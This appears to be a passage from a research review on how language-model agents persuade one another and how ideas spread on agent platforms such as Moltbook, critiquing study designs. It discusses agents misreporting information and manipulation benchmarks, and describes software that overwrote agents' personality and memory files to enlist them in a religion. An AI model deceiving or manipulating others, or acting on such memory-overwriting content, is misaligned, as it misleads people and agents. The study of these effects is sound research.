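Sender A is the better persuader, adding 5 points over sender B with either receiver. Switching from receiver Y to receiver X adds 40 points with either sender, eight times the effect of changing the sender.

Suppose one research group had tested A only on X, and another had tested B only on Y. They would have found 60% and 15%, and A would have seemed far more dangerous than B. If they had instead tested A on Y and B on X, they would have found 20% and 55%, and B would have seemed more dangerous. Comparing reach in two societies can mislead in the same way, and differences in their networks and claims add to the risk.

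*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a persuader's capability as its success rate and a listener's resistance as one minus that rate. For A and X alone, this gives a capability of 0.6 and a resistance of 0.4. Both numbers come from one measurement, so a researcher can't attribute either one to a single model without testing other partners.

The invented numbers may be plausible. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) paired several models as persuaders and decision-makers, and found that they differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. The two most susceptible models changed their decisions in almost half of the morally ambiguous scenarios, but persuasion mostly failed when the right choice was clear. Those models are now old, and a later literature review in *Assessing and Explaining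 the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, and that persuadability also depends on the subject.

Even small models can differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found one that hardly changed its beliefs whatever argument it was given. It also raises the possibility that harder-to-persuade models are worse at persuading others. If so, switching every agent in a society to a new model would change both how persuasive the agents are and how easily they are persuaded, and a rise in reach couldn't be attributed to either one alone.

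Small differences between senders take many conversations to detect. With receiver X, reliably distinguishing 60% from 55% takes about 1,500 conversations per sender, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power used for comparing runs. Distinguishing receiver X from receiver Y, with sender A, takes only about 20 conversations each. Each separate conversation counts as an observation, unlike each agent within a run. A study with a few dozen conversations per pair could easily detect differences in how gullible models are but miss differences in how persuasive they are.

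#### What would make it evidence of manipulation

The table shows that A is slightly more persuasive than B. It doesn't show that A manipulates anyone, and three additions would help.

**A true claim of equal plausibility.** If A also persuades X of a true claim 60% of the time, A may just be good at arguing, or X may accept anything. To match the claims, the researcher can ask X how probable it finds each one before it meets any sender, then choose a true and a false claim that it rates equally. X shouldn't have learned the truth in training, because that would give the true claim an unfair advantage.

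A neutral sender states the claim once and then makes conversation of the same length without arguing for it. If X still adopts the claim 50% of the time, A's efforts account for 10 of the 60 percentage points, and the other 50 come from X's willingness to believe what it hears. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) used a neutral condition with a matched number of turns, then looked at how agents carried out coding and web research tasks. It found no reliable sign that agents more susceptible to persuasion changed their behaviour more. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a changed action, and the definition of manipulation capability covers both.

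To count deceptive statements, a researcher has to record what the sender knew, because a false statement is deceptive only if the sender had reason to know better. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this with a relay in which one agent receives the true values of some squares on a map and reports them to a second agent that can't check them. Any mismatch is a misreport, but the usual label for a run records only whether at least one occurred, so a run with one misreport gets the same label as a run with ten.

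The count of deceptive statements can overstate or understate how much deception contributes to persuasion. A sender might tell many lies that convince nobody and persuade with its one honest argument, or it might mislead with a selection of true facts and score zero. Comparing A with a version that has the same goal but may say only true and complete things would show how much the deception contributes. If the honest version also persuades X 60% of the time, A's lies are still a fault, but they don't explain its effectiveness.

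### From agents to people

Language models can persuade people, at least in experiments. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a proposition such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5. These conversations moved people's stated beliefs in the model's assigned direction significantly more than conversations on an unrelated topic did, although, judging by the totals, the comparison group had only nine people.

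A model that persuades agents may not persuade people. Moore and colleagues compared people with simulated targets by having another language model rate, from 0 to 100, how human each conversation and its changes of belief looked. Real people scored 80.0 and a plainly prompted language model scored 64.7. A simulated target that keeps an explicit set of linked beliefs and updates their probabilities after each message scored 81.3.

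The plain model was also too easily persuaded. It moved towards the position of a deliberately naive persuader, while the target with explicit beliefs moved slightly away. Changing the simulated target also changed which of several leading models ranked as the best persuaders, so the receiver problem affects the order of the senders as well as their scores.

People also vary more than a town of identical models would suggest. In the conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed in detail, 44 people barely changed their views, while 40 changed them a lot early on and then partly changed back. A sender that persuades every copy of one model half the time might have the same average success rate among people, but persuade some of them much more often than others.

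The target with explicit beliefs scored high, which is encouraging, but seeming human to a judge is a limited test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses studies that treat raters' failure to tell simulated responses from human ones as evidence that a simulation is valid, but describes this only as purported evidence. A simulated person could write convincingly and still change its mind for reasons that wouldn't persuade a real person.

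Manipulation poses a further difficulty because current tests give inconsistent rankings of which models are good at it. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Rankings from the five tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately with one another (0.56), but those from the three tests of manipulation had almost no correlation with one another (0.03) or with the rest (0.06).

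This is partly because many capable models won't do the task. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests, one of which it refused entirely. On a test that asks for a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A society of such agents might spread very few planted falsehoods even if the agents were able to spread more.

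Dementaviciute and colleagues report that automated tests agree well with human judgements when they score the quality of arguments, but that the evidence is mixed for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour. Diffusion counts are the second kind of test. A model's success on agents is a reason to test it on people, but at present it doesn't predict the results well.

The crossed design could include people as a third column, with the same senders and claims as the agents. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) already includes some of the data this would need. Its participants answered 30 questions about their own susceptibility to persuasion, and its analysis recorded the strategies persuaders used in each conversation, including deception. The kinds of arguments varied a lot from one question to the next, but the amount of deception hardly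 did. With similar records for both people and agents, a researcher could check whether the senders that mislead agents most often are also the ones that mislead people. The researcher would have to use harmless claims and correct them afterwards, so it would remain unclear how well the results apply to fraud or politics.

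## Spread observed on live agent platforms

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the seed and knew which agents held it first. On a public platform, they start from existing posts and have to infer where an idea began, which agents had read it before repeating it, and whether a person told an agent to write about it.

### A religion on Moltbook

Most of this research uses Moltbook, a forum much like Reddit that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own computers. Every few hours, a timer called the heartbeat prompts the agent to read the forum and decide whether to post. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any time, on any subject.

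Nobody knows how many independent agents use Moltbook. In early February the site claimed more than 1.6 million, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, had told his own agent to register a million accounts. He also found that he could pose as any agent and edit any post.

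Within days of the launch, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Its imagery comes from crustaceans shedding their shells, and it has five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a Tsinghua University working paper, Li (2026) traced the religion to a 29 January post that read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain."

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 51 subscribers and 153 posts for the Crustafarianism community in data covering 27,269 agents, so only about 0.2% of the agents had subscribed. These subscribers are accounts, and one owner could run all 51. An agent can also subscribe without believing or repeating anything.

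Other figures depend on keywords, as the count of converts in *Project Sid* did. Li puts Crustafarianism at 0.51% of posts before a shutdown at the end of January and 0.18% after it, but the search terms listed in an earlier version of the paper include "prophet", which other religions also use. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) attributes several groups of posts to Crustafarianism, including one with the keywords "robotheism" and "covenant". The site has some 50 religious communities, so these groups may well be about different religions.

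### Ten thousand phrases and their first users

A more systematic approach is to search for every phrase that spreads. Yee and Koh did this in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, using an archive of 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 agents from 28 January to 20 February 2026. They grouped posts into a cascade when at least two agents used the same run of two to five words. The earliest post is the seed, and every agent that uses the phrase later is an adopter.

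The archive contained 10,323 identified cascades and about 8.6 million adoptions, or three adoptions per interaction, so a single post must often count as an adoption of several phrases. Most cascades were small, but a few were very large. In the distribution fitted to cascades of size 104 or more, about one in 37 has a size of at least 1,040.

Yee and Koh then tested whether agents were more likely to use a phrase after more exposures to it. Their first model gives the probability of adoption $p$ after $E$ exposures as

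$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-4.88+0.328E-0.0074E^2.$$

| Exposures | Probability of adoption |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 8.8% |
| 15 | 16.5% |
| 20 | 21.8% |

They call this saturating contagion, meaning that later exposures add less than earlier ones. That is true of the log-odds on the left of the equation. The probability itself rises faster and faster up to about a dozen exposures and only then levels off, which is the S-shape that earlier experiments took as a sign of complex contagion. But a formula of this kind bends upwards at first whenever it starts near zero and rises, so the fit doesn't settle which kind of contagion occurred. (Beyond 22 exposures the formula makes the probability fall, which may just be a side effect of the squared term.)

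The second model, a Cox model, relates exposure to how soon agents adopt a phrase. Each time an agent first uses the phrase, the model compares its number of exposures with those of the agents that haven't yet used it. If the agents that adopt the phrase usually have more exposures, exposure is associated with faster adoption.

Yee and Koh found the opposite effect, with each additional exposure associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption at any given moment. An agent with three exposures would therefore adopt at about 15% of the rate of an agent with none. This is hard to reconcile with the first model, in which the first exposure raises the odds of adoption by about 38%. Yee and Koh suggest that familiarity may put agents off a phrase, but saturation should only weaken the effect of further exposures, not make it negative.

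Abandoned accounts could produce the same result. Suppose that 20 of 100 agents post every day and the owners of the other 80 have lost interest. The 20 adopt a new phrase within days, after a few exposures each. The 80 never adopt it, but their exposure counts keep growing if the researcher includes every post they could have seen. The model would link many exposures with slow adoption even if each exposure made an active agent more likely to adopt. Yee and Koh class 93.5% of the agents as a low-activity periphery, so this is a serious possibility.

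Researchers can only infer exposure from this archive, which contains profiles, posts, comments, communities and interaction metrics. A post's presence on the forum doesn't show that a particular agent read it.

Shared phrases also rarely accompanied joint work. Yee and Koh identified 164 technical discussions as collaborations, and only 11 met their standard for a good result. The collaborations scored worse than similar discussions with a single agent, although they may have dealt with harder problems.

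### Copying or common origin

A phrase can appear to cascade through a platform even when agents do not copy it from each other. Li found expressions such as "my human" in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. Agents may have picked up the habit from other agents, but Li also found the phrase in Moltbook's instructions to agents, which suggest sharing something they have helped their human with. Anyone tracing the phrase by search would count the first agent to use it as the seed and thousands of later users as its followers, even though those followers had all read the same file.

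Agents can also produce the same phrase because they run on the same model. Suppose that 1,000 agents post in the same hour, and each has a 1% chance of ending its post with the same stock joke. On average, ten will, and the search would count one seed and nine adopters even if none of the ten had read another's post. Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 language models and found that models from different families converge on the same answers. Yee and Koh couldn't check for this because their archive doesn't record which model each agent runs on.

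How much similarity to expect without copying depends on which texts are compared. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. It found that answers to the same prompt scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even when they expressed different ideas, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The models' answers did converge, but less than a comparison with unrelated answers had suggested. A fair comparison on Moltbook would use agents that wrote about the same subject in the same kind of community before the phrase appeared there.

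Similar agents also gather in the same places. Owners interested in cryptocurrency send their agents to cryptocurrency communities, where the agents would use the same jargon even if they ignored one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined whether agents write differently after commenting on a post and found no measurable effect, which suggests that shared context explains much of the similarity.

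### How much people wrote or prompted

Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. Li therefore scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

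By this measure, 15.3% of agents were autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. These percentages cover only the 9,838 of the 55,932 agents that had posted at least five times, and they depend on the method. The earlier version of the paper, which covered fewer days and required only three posts, put the human-influenced share at 36.8%.

The shutdown may have raised the later figure. An agent that posts every four hours without prompting, except for one 48-hour gap while the site is down, would score about 1.6 over ten gaps including the long one, well within the human-influenced range. The earlier version's description of the method doesn't mention excluding such gaps. When Li looked at periods of a few days after the restart, 39% to 48% of active agents seemed autonomous. Li attributes the lower share over the full two weeks to irregularity that only shows up over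 longer periods, which may also be part of the explanation.

Li's main check on the method uses the same shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-influenced agents came back first. Elsewhere, though, Li writes that the heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators re-engaged. The earlier version also reported that irregular agents wrote more promotional posts and more often had owners with no Twitter followers. With more data, neither content nor ownership was significantly linked to timing. Li acknowledges that there is no set of posts of known origin to test the classification against.

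This weakens the claim about Crustafarianism. Li classifies the account that made its first post as irregular, and notes that none of six widely reported phenomena, including the religion and manifestos against humanity, started with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. If only 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time ($0.847^4\approx 0.51$). Li also considers the founding post too deliberately absurd for an agent to have written, but this is weak evidence because language models can easily write absurd posts. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that such content didn't surprise him because models are trained on both Reddit and science fiction.

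The evidence for coordinated accounts is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected up to 5 February, almost all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. A phrase that spread among these accounts would look like a cascade between four agents, even though a single operator may have run all four.

### What happens when the main posters stop

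If agents pass an idea on, it should outlast its first promoters. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this in Moltbook posts up to 18 March. They first removed the half of the 1.4 million posts that mentioned a cryptocurrency token from a spam campaign. They then used keywords and a language model to narrow the rest to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 accounts, that tried to get other agents to pass something on. To trace the effects, they searched for other posts with the same links or names, the same run of ten words, or a similar meaning.

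One account or a few had written most of the posts in several groups that at first looked like successful spread. In one campaign, an agent asked others to post in a particular community and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts posted at such similar, regular intervals that one person probably ran them all. Some other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven did. The researchers conclude that the campaign spread at most one step from its source.

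Crustafarianism was the only partial exception. One account again wrote most of the posts, but other agents kept posting about the religion for a little longer after that account slowed down. The idea may still not have spread from agent to agent. The religion had a website that attracted human visitors, and some of them may have told their agents to join. It also offered software that overwrote an agent's personality and memory files with its teachings, which would make the agent a member without persuading it. Other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing the installation instructions.

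Papadopoulos and colleagues searched only for open attempts to recruit, so they would have missed a joke or habit that agents picked up without being asked. For ideas spread by open recruitment, their timelines are better evidence than a phrase count because they show what happens after the source stops posting.

### What a planted phrase would add

Even an accurate headcount is hard to interpret without a known seed. If hundreds of agents join the same activity, the count doesn't show whether they heard about it from one another.

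A researcher could learn more about spread on Moltbook by planting a harmless invented saying, such as "a polite heron never counts the lanterns". Agents are very unlikely to produce this saying by chance, so a later post containing it almost certainly derives from the planted one. The researcher could write 20 such sayings, post ten chosen at random, and search for the other ten as the unseeded control.

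Small variations in the saying would also help trace its route. If the saying has a heron in one community and a pelican in another, an agent that repeats the pelican version probably got it, directly or indirectly, from the second community. Assigning the sayings to communities at random, many times over, would even out differences between the agents in each community. The researcher could stop posting after a day and count how many new agents use each saying in the following weeks.

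An owner might find the saying about the heron funny and tell an agent to repeat it, and a search for the exact wording would miss any agent that paraphrased it. The researcher also wouldn't know which agents had read the saying and ignored it, unless Moltbook shared its records of what each agent had loaded.
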